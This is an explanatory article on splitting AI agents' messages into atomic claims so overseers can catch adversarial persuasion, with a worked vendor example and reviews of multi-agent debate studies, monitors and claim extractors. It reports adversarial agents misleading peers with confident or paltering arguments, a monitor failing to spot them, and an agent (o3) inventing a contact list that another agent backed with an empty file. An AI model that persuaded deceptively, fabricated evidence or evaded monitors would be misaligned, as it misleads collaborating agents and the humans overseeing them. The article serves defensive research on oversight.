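# Splitting AI Agents' Messages into Claims to Catch Adversarial Persuasion

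## What does it mean to split an agent's message into claims?

Splitting messages into claims is a proposed safeguard for teams of AI agents. An AI agent here means a language model inside software that lets it plan, act, check the result and repeat. Agents that work together write to each other, mostly in ordinary prose, and one can persuade the others of a false conclusion. The proposed software breaks each message into single statements, works out which statements support or undermine others, and checks each one against evidence. A human or machine overseer can then hold back the statements that fail.

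### What agents send each other

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, call a system multi-agent when its agents "can affect what each other does or knows". Agents can do this through messages, calls from one program to another, or shared files. Reid and colleagues found that deliberate teams of agents were still rare in business in mid-2026, with coding tools the main exception. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents one such team, an experimental feature that users have to switch on. A lead agent hands out work, teammates pick tasks from a shared list, and each agent has a mailbox, which is a file the others write to. The software rejects mailbox entries in the wrong format, but false entries in the right format still get through.

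Agents from different makers can talk through A2A, a protocol that Google published in 2025. An A2A message can hold text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data. The receiver can't see the sender's tools, memory or internal plan (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*), so it has to judge the message on its content.

According to *What Should Agents Say?* (Huang, Wu and Zhang, 2026), designers of agent teams usually fix who speaks and when but leave the wording to the agents. For *What Do Agents Communicate?*, Chun and Ahmed (2026) collected 41,330 exchanges from five kinds of three-agent team and had a language model label what each reply contained. Most replies held an answer and some reasoning. Verification, or rechecking the reasoning, appeared in 30% to 44% of replies when designers gave agents opposing stances to debate. It appeared in at most 1.2% in the plainest set-up, where uniform agents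 took turns revising the last solution. The teams ran on two open models of modest size, so the exact rates may not hold for current models.

### How one accepted falsehood travels

In a standard team, everything an agent writes goes into a shared history that every later agent reads before writing. A false claim that a single agent accepts therefore becomes a premise for every agent downstream (Ghosh, 2026, *PCM*).

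*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable test for whether an agent has accepted a falsehood. The agent has accepted it if its output logically implies the falsehood, or if its conclusion would no longer hold without it. The second condition matters because an agent can build on a false premise without ever repeating it, and a search for the original wording then finds nothing.

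They also model the spread as an infection, in which each colleague who already holds the falsehood has an independent chance β of passing it on in a given round. An agent that listens to k such colleagues then adopts it with probability 1 − (1 − β)ᵏ. For a network of agents that broadcast to one another, Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37. At that value, one colleague passes on the falsehood 37% of the time, and three together do so about 75% of the time. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports that even agents not assigned to persuade pass on some of the influence.

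Reid and colleagues describe a case with no adversary. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a workspace. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name. Every agent that later found the file took it as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days while humans kept telling them it did not exist.

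### Who the overseer is

Reid and colleagues define oversight as keeping agents' activity visible enough that the responsible humans can interpret it and step in. More agents mean more messages to read, and messages that are harder to follow, so much of the reading falls to other AI systems. These differ mainly in what they may do about a bad message:

- A person running one of Anthropic's teams can open any teammate's transcript, write to that teammate directly, or stop it.
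- Sentinel agents, which *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) describes, watch the traffic and raise alerts. A separate coordinator decides whether to isolate an agent.
- The "warden" that Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, built reads a whole conversation and privately advises the party at risk. It cannot block anything.
- The software layer of Xie and colleagues sits between the agents and can stop a message before anyone receives it.

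"Overseer" below means a person or AI system that reads agents' messages and can hold back, query or overrule them. A warden is therefore somewhat less than a full overseer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) sorts the ways software developers oversee agents into control beforehand, joint planning, live monitoring and review afterwards. Claim-splitting fits live monitoring and later review, since the same software can screen messages in transit or replay old logs to find where a falsehood came in.

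### Persuasion by content and hidden instructions

Most research on agent security concerns a different threat. In prompt injection, the best-known example, someone plants a command in text that an agent will read, and the agent obeys it. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that 66% dealt with injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules) and similar manipulation of a model's input.

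*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) argues that a hostile party can attack an agent without giving it a command. The paper classifies attacks by whether the hostile text comes straight from the user or from a document the agent finds, and by whether it carries instructions or only information. Earlier work had left out attacks that use only information in a found document. For example, suppose two notes on a ticket-seller's website both offer an airline ticket for £100. One tells the agent to ignore cheaper competitors, and a filter that looks for instructions might catch it. The other promises a 90% refund after three days. It contains no instruction for the filter to catch, and whether it is a trap depends on whether the seller will pay the refund.

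In Schlichtkrull's tests, all 19 models passed most of the misleading documents on to their users. An agent that believed nothing it read would be useless, so Schlichtkrull proposes automated fact-checking, which means choosing the claims worth checking, finding evidence, weighing the source, reaching a verdict and explaining it.

Schlichtkrull wrote about web pages, but a teammate's message also reaches an agent as text to reason from, and the agent probably has less reason to doubt it. Confirming the sender's identity doesn't establish that the message can be trusted. As Ghosh points out, a digital signature proves who sent a message, but the sender is the party in doubt.

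Adversarial persuasion means messages that use argument and information, rather than hidden commands, to move other agents to a conclusion that the sender has reason to think is false or harmful. The adversary is the agent or person behind the messages. Much persuasion is harmless. Wachowiak and colleagues, following earlier work, separate rational persuasion, which relies on sound arguments, from manipulation, which misrepresents facts or exploits biases. An overseer has to stop manipulation without blocking rational persuasion, and the two can be hard to tell apart in a single message.

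### A purchasing agent's message

Suppose a purchasing agent sends this to the agent that signs a company's contracts:

> Vendor A had two outages last quarter. They followed its change of chief executive in March. Vendor B has had no outages since we approved it. We should therefore move to Vendor B before Friday.

Every factual sentence in the message is true, but the purchasing agent leaves out that the company approved Vendor B only nine days ago. Nine days without an outage is almost no evidence of reliability. If outages happen at random, a vendor with Vendor A's rate of two per quarter would go nine days without one about 82% of the time.

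Decomposition turns the message into a list of atomic claims, which are minimal statements that a checker can judge true or false one at a time. Each has to make sense alone, so "they", "it" and "we" have to go:

- c1: Vendor A had two outages last quarter.
- c2: Vendor A's two outages last quarter followed its change of chief executive in March.
- c3: Vendor B has had no outages since the company approved it.
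- c4: The company should move to Vendor B before Friday.

Even this short list takes some judgement. Taken literally, c2 means only that one event came after another, but many readers will infer that the first caused the second. *TRUST Agents* (2026), a fact-checking system for news, tries to catch this by having a language model list the claims, any causal links, and a formula for how the claims combine. c4 is a recommendation, which counts as a claim because someone can accept or reject it, but outage logs can't show whether it is right.

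The next step is to link the claims. A support relation holds when accepting one claim gives a reason to accept another. Here, c1, c2 and c3 all support c4. An attack relation holds when accepting a claim gives a reason to reject another claim or the step from one claim to another. ("Attack" has only this meaning from here on.) An argument graph shows claims as points and these relations as arrows. Argument mining is the automatic extraction of such a graph from text. The graph for the message is below, with the missing fact that the company approved Vendor B nine days ago added as c5.

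```
c1 ────supports────▶ c4
c2 ────supports────▶ c4
c3 ────supports────▶ c4
           ▲
        attacks
           │
          c5   (true, but absent from the message)
```

The arrow from c5 points to the link between c3 and c4 rather than to either claim, because c3 is still true and Vendor B may still turn out to be excellent. Claim c5 weakens the unstated assumption that makes c3 support c4, which is that enough time has passed since approval to show how reliable Vendor B is. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called such an assumption a warrant. *GroundWork* (2026), a system that turns collections of documents into argument graphs, includes warrants in its graphs, with arrows for whatever supports them. A statement like c5, which weakens a warrant without denying the evidence or the conclusion, is an undercutter.

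Software can draw an attack arrow only from a statement it has. In one pattern that *ArgRE* (2026) uses for negotiations between agents, an arrow runs from a critique to the proposal it explicitly rejects, so someone must have written the critique first. *The Argument is the Explanation* (2025) describes a test on a risk assessment written by agents. Researchers put facts chosen to contradict statements in the assessment into a separate file, and the software identified the attack links. In the vendor case, nobody has supplied c5, so the graph of the message as sent shows three supports and no attack.

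### The five steps

The full method is to decompose the message into claims, relate the claims to each other, verify them, decide what to do about each, and then release the message or return it. The layer that Xie and colleagues built is a working example, though it combines some of these steps.

The software intercepts a message and splits it into claims about the outside world and claims about the task, such as constraints and decisions. It then relates each claim to a running graph of everything the team has said. The graph records where each claim came from and how claims are linked, with labels such as "supports" and "contradicts", and keeps confirmed claims separate from unconfirmed ones.

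Verification means deciding whether evidence supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. The layer marks a claim green if the confirmed part of the graph implies it, red if the confirmed part contradicts it, and yellow if neither holds. Ghosh's protocol similarly labels claims proven, unproven or failed, but its rule for evidence is stricter, since an agent's word alone never makes a claim proven. When one agent asks another to pay a refund and asserts that a manager approved it, that the tests passed and that it fetched the order from the right site, each assertion needs its own record, written by some party other than the agent making the request.

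The decision is mostly about the yellow claims, because looking up evidence takes time and money. Xie and colleagues offer three policies. The least expensive forwards yellow claims tagged as uncertain. The strictest fully checks all of them against outside sources. The middle one checks only those from agents whose output many other agents depend on.

In the last step, the layer either releases the message or returns it to the sender. If even one claim is red, the layer holds the whole message and sends it back with the rejected claim, the conflicting evidence and an order to rewrite. After a set number of failed attempts, the layer removes the claims that are still red and releases the rest.

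Researchers grade the separate steps with two scores, F1 and AUC. F1 runs from 0 to 1 (or 0 to 100) and combines the share of true items a tool finds with the share of its reports that are right. A tool that finds half of the real links in a text, and is right about three quarters of the links it reports, gets 0.6. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random bad item as more suspect than a random good one, so guessing would score 50%.

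Splitting a message into claims is meant to catch a falsehood without losing the useful parts of the message. An outright lie is the clearest case. Suppose the purchasing agent had written that Vendor A had six outages, but the company's log lists two. Then c1 turns red, the message goes back with the log entry attached, and the true statement about Vendor B still reaches the agent that signs contracts. The team would lose that statement if the overseer could only accept or reject whole messages.

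The message as written would probably pass. If the company's records are in order, c1, c2 and c3 are marked green. The recommendation, c4, stays yellow because no record can confirm or refute it. Since no claim is red, the layer releases the message. The agent that signs contracts now sees three verified facts in front of a bad recommendation, which may make it more trusting than if nobody had checked. The worry about the method is that the deception may not lie in any single claim. Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering.

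To confirm that Vendor B has had no outages since approval, a checker must look up when the company approved it. The checker therefore finds the missing fact, the approval date, but returns only "true".

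## How easily does one persuasive agent mislead a group?

Splitting messages into claims takes time and money, so it is worth doing only if agents that read whole messages are easy to mislead and nothing simpler protects them. Researchers have tested both points, mostly with multi-agent debate, a procedure that uses several models together to get better answers.

### How multi-agent debate works

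Each agent first answers the same question alone. It then reads the others' answers and arguments and answers again. After a few such rounds, software takes a majority vote over the final answers. (Debate is also a proposed way for humans to oversee AI, which is a separate use.)

Much of a group's advantage over a single agent comes from voting. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 78% of the time. Discussion can raise that figure, because one agent may spot another's mistake, but it also makes the agents' errors more alike. If all three end up copying one agent, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

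*From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) cites an earlier finding that most of debate's benefit comes from the voting. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared three rounds of debate with agents that only reflected on their own answers. Debate brought limited gains in accuracy, and every agent agreed on a wrong answer more often. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, accuracy could fall as the debate went on because agents often dropped right answers after reading their peers' reasoning. This happened even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, and without any agent trying to mislead the others.

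### What one dishonest member does

In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) put a single adversary into such debates, using coherent, confident, misleading arguments and no hidden commands. Overall accuracy fell by 10–40%, and agreement on wrong answers rose by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds did not reliably help, nor did simple defensive prompts. Letting agents retrieve documents could make things worse, because even poor material made flawed arguments look more credible.

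When an adversary takes an honest agent's place, a group's accuracy can fall both because the adversary misleads the others and because the group loses the honest agent's help. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects by changing one agent in a three-agent panel that worked on hard mathematics problems. Three honest copies of Llama-3.1-70B finished with 42% accuracy. When gpt-oss-120b replaced one of them as an honest agent, the honest agents finished with 71%. When gpt-oss-120b was instead told to argue for a wrong answer, the honest agents finished with 22%. That is 20 points lower than the all-Llama panel and 49 points lower than the panel with an honest gpt-oss-120b, which is the panel the operators thought they had. The 71% appears to include gpt-oss-120b's own answers, so not all of the gain from adding it came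 from persuading the Llama agents.

Stronger models were harder to mislead, though not on every set of problems. Nilayam and colleagues took the problems that every honest agent got right at first and measured the share on which at least one of those agents was wrong by the end. In groups of Llama agents, making one agent an adversary raised that share from 13.6% to 30.8%. With GPT-4.1 agents on the same problems, it rose only from 8.7% to 9.1%. But on a set of science problems, a GPT-4.1 adversary raised the share for GPT-4.1 agents from 0.4% to 7.3%.

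### Why one stubborn agent can be enough

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, explain such results with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people in a group revise their opinions. An agent's belief is a set of probabilities over the possible answers. In each round, agent i updates it as follows:

bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)[αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)]

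Here sᵢ is agent i's starting belief and bᵢ(t) is its current belief. The parameter γᵢ measures the agent's attachment to its starting belief, αᵢ measures its resistance to peers, and wᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to agent j. These weights add up to 1.

If nobody is attached to a starting belief (γ = 0) and one agent never changes its opinion (α = 1), every other agent with a path to it ends up adopting that opinion. Each round pulls the others a little towards the fixed agent, and nothing pulls them back. The fixed agent doesn't have to be competent or well regarded, as long as its opinion gets some weight.

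If the honest agents do keep some attachment to their starting beliefs, the group settles on a mixture of beliefs, and the adversary's share of that mixture depends on its position in the network. Let ψ, between 0 and 1, measure how strongly an honest agent is influenced by its peers relative to its own starting belief. In a star-shaped network, where all messages pass through one central agent, an adversary at the centre has a share of 1/N + ψ(N − 1)/N in a group of N. With six agents and ψ = 0.5, that is 58%. The share falls to about 23% for an adversary at the edge of the star, and is about 31% if all six agents can talk to each other and weigh each other equally.

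Abedini and colleagues then ran groups of six agents for ten rounds on commonsense questions and on questions about which software tool to use. They tried six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They counted how often an honest agent started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, using only questions that the honest agents got right when no adversary was present. Averaged over all models, this happened 65% of the time with the adversary at the centre, 33% with everyone connected and 24% with the adversary at the edge. The theory predicts this order, but the closeness to the shares above is partly luck, since ψ = 0.5 is only an illustration and a share of opinion isn't a rate of lost answers. Abedini and colleagues later fitted the formula to the beliefs that agents reported each round. It accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model and the task,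 although the agents never computed it.

A lead agent that hands out work and collects results is roughly at the centre of a star network, so an overseer with a limited budget should probably check the lead agent's messages first.

Abedini and colleagues found that going from four agents to eight generally reduced the damage, which seems to conflict with Kraidia and colleagues' findings. Both could be right under the model. If honest agents spread their attention evenly, an adversary outside the centre loses influence as the group grows. But if the adversary keeps a fixed share of their attention regardless of group size, its influence levels off above zero. The effect of group size therefore depends heavily on what makes agents attend to a message.

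### Length and confidence pass for good reasoning

In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had models try to persuade each other to change their answers. They define the persuasion rate as the share of cases in which the listener switched to the answer the persuader argued for. On factual questions, they counted only listeners that started with the right answer.

Showing the listener the persuader's written-out reasoning raised the rate from 46.3% to 65.8%. Zhao and colleagues then replaced that reasoning with other text to see what caused the increase. Meaningless padding of the same length gave 62.3%, and random tokens gave 61.6%. Repeating the conclusion gave 70.9%, more than the real reasoning. Content still had some effect, since another model's reasoning about the same question lowered the rate to 32.4%, below the rate with no reasoning. Zhao and colleagues attribute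 this drop to flawed or contradictory reasoning.

They also looked for signs of which parts of the persuader's message one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, used. In one case, each token (a word or part of a word) of the persuader's conclusion received about twenty times as much attention in the final layer as each token of the explanation. Attention is the weight a model gives a token when producing its next output. When they hid the conclusion and kept the reasoning, the model was no longer persuaded. That result is suggestive at best, because hiding the conclusion also hides which answer the persuader wanted.

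Other experiments mostly agree that longer messages mislead more. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), a single adversary lowered the deciding agent's accuracy more on most tasks when it wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence. Agarwal and Khanna (2025) found a less regular pattern in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*. They used questions that tempt people into common errors, such as whether sharks can get cancer. One agent explained the true answer neutrally, another argued passionately for a false one, and a judge read both once and picked an answer. The same model played all three roles, and they repeated the test with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

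The score is the judge's total confidence on the questions it got wrong, divided by its total confidence on all questions, so more confident mistakes count more. A judge that is wrong on three questions out of ten, and twice as confident on those three as on the rest, scores 6/13, or 0.46, compared with 0.30 if every mistake counted equally. Most of the models scored best when both answers had a limit of 90 to 120 words. Very short answers may give a judge too little information, and long ones leave more room for rhetoric. Since both sides had the same limit, the test doesn't show what happens when only the adversary writes at length.

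A confident but inaccurate agent can also sway others when no agent is trying to deceive. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models diagnosed plant diseases from photographs and recorded whose reasoning had led them to change a diagnosis. Grok-4.20 was among the least accurate of the three and revised its own diagnosis in only 1.3% of cases, yet Qwen-VL credited Grok-4.20's reasoning for 324 changes of diagnosis.

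Splitting a message into claims reduces ten repetitions of a conclusion to one claim and removes padding. But this helps only whoever reads the list of claims. If the overseer then releases the original message, the receiving agent is still exposed to its length and tone.

### A monitor that reads the whole transcript

*Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest drops in accuracy. Three honest agents and one adversary debated 400 difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds, and the researchers repeated the whole set three times. The honest agents all ran Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They answered 68.9% of the questions correctly without the adversary and 25.4% with it. With the strongest earlier persuader tested, they answered 42.8% correctly. On four other sets of questions, accuracy fell by 38 to 53 percentage points.

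These agents were easier to mislead than most. Ju and colleagues had prompted one of the three to be extremely suggestible, and the other two to balance their own reasoning against their peers' arguments. In one recorded debate, the question was what Python returns for the sum of 1, 2, 3 and 4. One of the latter two agents had answered 10. It then read the adversary's assertion that the sum is 12, agreed with the calculation and changed its answer.

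Ju and colleagues also gave every finished debate to a monitor, which read all the arguments and answers and had to name the adversary or declare every agent honest. It named the right agent in 13.0% of debates with an adversary and accused an honest agent in 20.5% of debates without one. If one debate in ten had an adversary, then over 1,000 debates the monitor would catch 13 of the 100 adversaries and accuse an honest agent in about 185 of the other 900 debates, so its accusations would be too unreliable to act on.

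The monitor did better against the earlier persuaders, identifying between 27% and 60% of them, so it could evidently detect cruder manipulation. It was the same 9-billion-parameter model as the honest agents, with extended reasoning switched off, and it replied with only a single digit. It had no answer key, so to detect a wrong argument it had to be more accurate on the subject than the agents that had just been misled. A current frontier model would probably do much better.

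Reading whole messages in this way is therefore a weak baseline, and beating it is only weak evidence for claim-splitting. The Python example does favour claim-splitting, though, because "1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 12" is a single false claim that a calculator can refute, yet it persuaded an honest agent that had already given the right answer. It is unknown how many of the adversary's other arguments rested on claims this easy to check.

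### Filtering messages or training the readers

Ju and colleagues tested four defences. Three filter what each honest agent reads, and the fourth retrains the honest agents. The table gives the honest agents' accuracy.

| Defence | No adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| Hide the dissenting reply with the least support | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| Hide the reply that a verifying model scores lowest, if it scores below the reader's own | 68.3% | 36.8% |
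| Hide replies from agents less confident than the reader | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| Train the honest agents against persuasion | 71.3% | 68.8% |

All three filters keep or drop whole replies, based on the reply's popularity, its general plausibility or its author's confidence. A well-written false argument can pass all three. The popularity filter can also fail once the adversary has won over one agent, because the adversary's answer may no longer be the least popular. The layer that Xie and colleagues built instead checks individual claims in transit, an approach Ju and colleagues did not test.

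To train the model, the researchers collected moments from debates with the adversary and had the honest model write several replies to each. Some replies kept the answer that the agent had given at the same point in a debate without the adversary, and others changed it. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the replies that kept the answer, without supplying the correct answers. The trained agents also resisted the strongest earlier persuader, which they had not trained against, with 68.1% accuracy.

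Such training might just make agents stubborn. In the formula of Abedini and colleagues, raising γ or α reduces the influence of a colleague who is right as much as that of an adversary. The trained agents' accuracy in honest debates did rise slightly, from 68.9% to 71.3%, which is somewhat reassuring. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) addressed the problem by training on both misleading persuasion and valid corrections. On safety questions, this raised a small Llama model's accuracy under misleading persuasion from 4.21% to 76.54%. It also made the model more open to corrections, which training only for resistance did not.

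Milder measures can also make a group harder to mislead. Zhao and colleagues found that models with a switchable reasoning mode resisted wrong answers better when it was on, and that prompting the listener to look for unsupported or purely rhetorical claims also helped. In the Llama panel of one adversary and two honest agents, Nilayam and colleagues replaced one honest agent with an honest agent running another model, and the share of right answers lost fell from 30.8% to 6.1%.

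Ju and colleagues did not adapt their adversary to the defences, so their results don't show how well the defences would hold against an adversary that knows about them. Abedini and colleagues tested such an adversary against a defence that scores each agent on ten warm-up questions and tells the others how far to trust it. With GPT-5 mini, the scores cut the adversary's success rate from 19% to 2%. But an adversary that earned a good score by answering the warm-up questions honestly succeeded 83% of the time. Updating the scores on a random fifth of the later questions lowered this to 35%, which was still higher than the 19% without scores.

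Hardening the receivers is nonetheless a serious alternative to claim-splitting. It nearly removed the damage in the hardest of these tests, and once the training is done it needs no checker in the message path. But a company can retrain only models whose weights it can change, which often excludes agents from another maker. Hardening may also be less suited to ordinary work than to these multiple-choice tests, in which each agent has its own answer to return to. In the vendor example, the agent that signs contracts has no earlier opinion about Vendor B's reliability and depends on the purchasing agent for the facts. If it were trained to stand by its own answer, it still would not know that the company approved Vendor B nine days ago.

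## What is kept and what is lost when a message becomes a list of claims?

Splitting text into claims comes from automated fact-checking. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measures how much of a machine-written biography is true. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit for this, because ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. *FActScore* therefore breaks each biography into atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and scores it by the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58%.

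Many later methods follow this procedure. The original score also gives every fact equal weight. An overseer shouldn't do the same, because in a message with thirty true claims and one false one, the decision may depend on the false one.

### From message to list

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a more careful method called Claimify. It goes through a text sentence by sentence, using nearby sentences as context.

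In Claimify, a language model first selects the sentences that assert something checkable and removes any uncheckable wording from them. The first three sentences of the purchasing agent's message would be kept. The fourth recommends moving to Vendor B before Friday, and Claimify would probably discard it, because it treats advice as unverifiable. Discarding advice makes sense for fact-checking, but here it would delete the conclusion the purchasing agent is arguing for and leave c1, c2 and c3 with nothing to support. An extractor for agents' messages therefore has to keep recommendations and label them as such.

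The model then resolves references such as "they", "its" and "we". It accepts a reading if a group of readers would probably agree on it. Otherwise, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear and checkable. *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (2026) likewise advises against producing a confident claim when the extractor can't tell whom or what a sentence is about. But if the overseer later releases the original message, a dropped sentence reaches the receiver unchecked. Marking such sentences yellow or sending them back for rewording would be safer.

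Next, the model splits each sentence into claims that stand alone. It puts anything it inferred from context in square brackets, so that a reader can see what the sender didn't write. Claim c1, "Vendor A had two outages last quarter", needs a bracket giving the date of the quarter, because an overseer who replays the log six months later would otherwise check the wrong one.

Resolving references before splitting a message into claims seems to work best. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) tested several arrangements, and this order gave the closest match to human-written lists, with an F1 of 81.8 using Gemini-3-Pro. The score counts shared words, so it penalises good claims that are worded differently.

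The last step is to check that the source entails each claim, meaning that if the source is true, the claim must be true. This catches claims the extractor invented. Metropolitansky and Larson used a language model for this check, and its results matched their own judgement on 75 of 80 claims.

### How much the extractors miss

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three rival extractors, VeriScore, SAFE and DnD, on 396 answers from Microsoft's Bing Chat. GPT-4o ran all four.

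| Method | Claims that the source entails | Checkable details that the claims cover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |

For most of these methods, leaving out details is a bigger problem than adding unsupported ones. Claimify rarely produces a claim the text doesn't support, but it misses about one in eight checkable details, and VeriScore misses almost half. DnD covers the most, but more than a tenth of its claims don't follow from the text.

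Whether a claim can stand alone is harder to judge by eye. Suppose that in a podcast about electric cars, someone says he supports government regulation, and the extractor writes only that he "supports government regulations". The claim looks complete, but a checker might find that he opposes regulating AI and mark it false. Metropolitansky and Larson wrote a second version of each claim with all its context restored, searched for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. When the evidence came from Google Search, the two verdicts conflicted for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and for 12% to 13% of the other extractors' claims.

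More recent measurements vary with the text and the model. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the authors checked 410 claims by hand and found that one misstated its source and 13 couldn't stand alone. Those claims came from factual answers, which are fairly easy to split. Peer reviews are closer to agents' messages, since they mix facts with questions, recommendations and opinions. On peer reviews, *Peerify* (2026) reports an F1 for claim extraction of 0.915 for GPT-5-mini and 0.707 for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B's precision was 0.889, which implies that it missed about four claims in ten. The researchers used it anyway, partly because extraction is the high-volume stage, where the cost of a larger model adds up. Cost would also favor a small model for an overseer that reads every message.

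An extractor can also correct a falsehood without anyone noticing. Suppose the purchasing agent writes that Vendor A had six outages, but the extractor has already seen the log, which shows two, and writes "two" in the claim. The claim passes the check, and the original message is delivered with the false number still in it. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) guards against this by telling the extractor to copy claims word for word. However, claims have to be rewritten to stand alone. Claimify's brackets could be a compromise if the extractor also left the sender's words unchanged.

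### How small a claim should be

Claims that are too large hide errors. For example, a single claim might combine three parts: that Vendor A had six outages last quarter, that the outages followed its change of chief executive, and that Vendor B has had none since approval. If two parts are true and one is false, *CREDENCE* (2026) explains, strong evidence for the true parts can outweigh the evidence against the false one, and the checker then accepts the whole claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found this pattern among its own system's mistakes. Splitting the claim helps only if the software combines the verdicts on the parts sensibly. A majority vote would still accept the whole claim, because two of its three parts are true. *CREDENCE* describes a rule that rejects the whole if any part is refuted.

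Claims that are too small lose the conditions that made them true. If the extractor shortens c3 to "Vendor B has had no outages", one outage five years ago would refute the claim, and the overseer would reject a statement that was true as written. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of France's population, which is 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. The figure is hard to check without the date and the exclusion, but if one claim includes both, a wrong year makes the whole claim false even if the rest is right.

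Their solution keeps a core statement and attaches each condition as a separate qualifier. The checker then marks which piece is wrong. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, this method's scores were slightly closer to human scores than those of either rival method, with all five models tested. With the largest Qwen model, the average error was 0.082, compared with 0.090 for VeriScore, which leaves conditions inside the sentence.

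Qualifiers might help more with the vendor message than those numbers would lead one to expect. Claim c3 would become "Vendor B has had no outages", with the qualifier "since the company approved it". Liu and colleagues ask the checker only to mark wrong pieces, but an overseer could also ask it to fill in each qualifier's value. The checker would then have to report that the approval was nine days ago, which the purchasing agent left out.

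Splitting has no obvious stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson split the claim that California and New York banned plastic bags into one claim per state, and show that one could go on to "California exists". They didn't score claims on how small they are, both for this reason and because earlier work had found that smaller claims don't consistently improve fact-checking. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) argues that fixed splitting instructions work poorly because some passages contain many more facts than others, and it adjusts the splitting to each case.

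### "Therefore", "probably" and "before Friday"

Even a flawless list of claims leaves out much of a message. The purchasing agent wrote that the company should *therefore* move to Vendor B. In the list, that recommendation becomes c4 and loses its "therefore", so a checker can give a verdict on all four claims without asking whether the first three justify the fourth. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) lists lost causal, comparative and contrastive links among the errors that make later verdicts wrong.

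The formula that *TRUST Agents* attaches to its claims recovers part of this. It can record that a statement holds only if all its parts do, but that doesn't settle whether three true facts are enough to justify a decision. *LoReFact* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a dataset and a score that penalises faulty logic as well as false content. An overseer could also state the inference as a separate claim, such as "these three facts are sufficient reason to move". The nine-day approval undermines that claim.

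The order of the sentences disappears too, although order alone can suggest a cause.

Extractors can mishandle hedges in two ways. If the sender writes that Vendor B is "probably" more reliable and the extractor drops "probably", the overseer may reject a claim that nobody made, though the entailment check should catch this. Many extractors also skip hedged statements altogether. *Peerify* filters out speculative statements and rhetorical questions, and the extraction instructions in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) exclude speculative language. In a persuasive message, a suggestion phrased as a possibility or a question can still sway the reader, but no checker would examine it after such filtering.

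Removing emphasis, urgency and tone shields the checker from the padding and repetition that persuaded models in Zhao and colleagues' tests. But an unexplained deadline or a conclusion stated five times may be a sign of manipulation, and software that deletes duplicate claims also removes the record of how often each one was made.

These signs are probably weak. Honest agents have deadlines too, and the monitor that Ju and colleagues tested usually failed to identify the adversary even though its input included all the rhetoric. It therefore seems better to withhold tone from the checker that decides whether claims are true. The overseer can store the original message and a count of repetitions alongside the list, and have a separate model look for pressure.

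### True claims from a false message

A split preserves truth if the message is true exactly when every claim on the list is true. The entailment check tests only whether the claims must be true if the message is true, so a message can still be false when every claim taken from it is true.

Lo, Shalin and colleagues, in *Claim Verification with Adversarial Reasoning and Planning*, give an example of how splitting a text can lose information. The text states that the star of the film *Respiro* appeared in a movie with Tom Cruise, and that Bonnie Hunt costarred in the same movie. A naive split produces the claim "Bonnie Hunt costarred in the same movie", which nobody can check on its own. Changing "the same movie" to "a movie" makes it checkable, but now the two claims could be true of different films. Write A(x) for "x featured the star of *Respiro* and Tom Cruise" and B(x) for "x featured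 Bonnie Hunt". The text asserts that a single film did both, ∃x (A(x) ∧ B(x)). This implies the separate claims ∃x A(x) and ∃x B(x), but they don't imply the original, even together.

Lo and colleagues connect all mentions of the movie to one point in a graph, and their revised list includes a claim that one movie featured all three actors. This restores the lost information, but the added claim is essentially the original statement before it was split.

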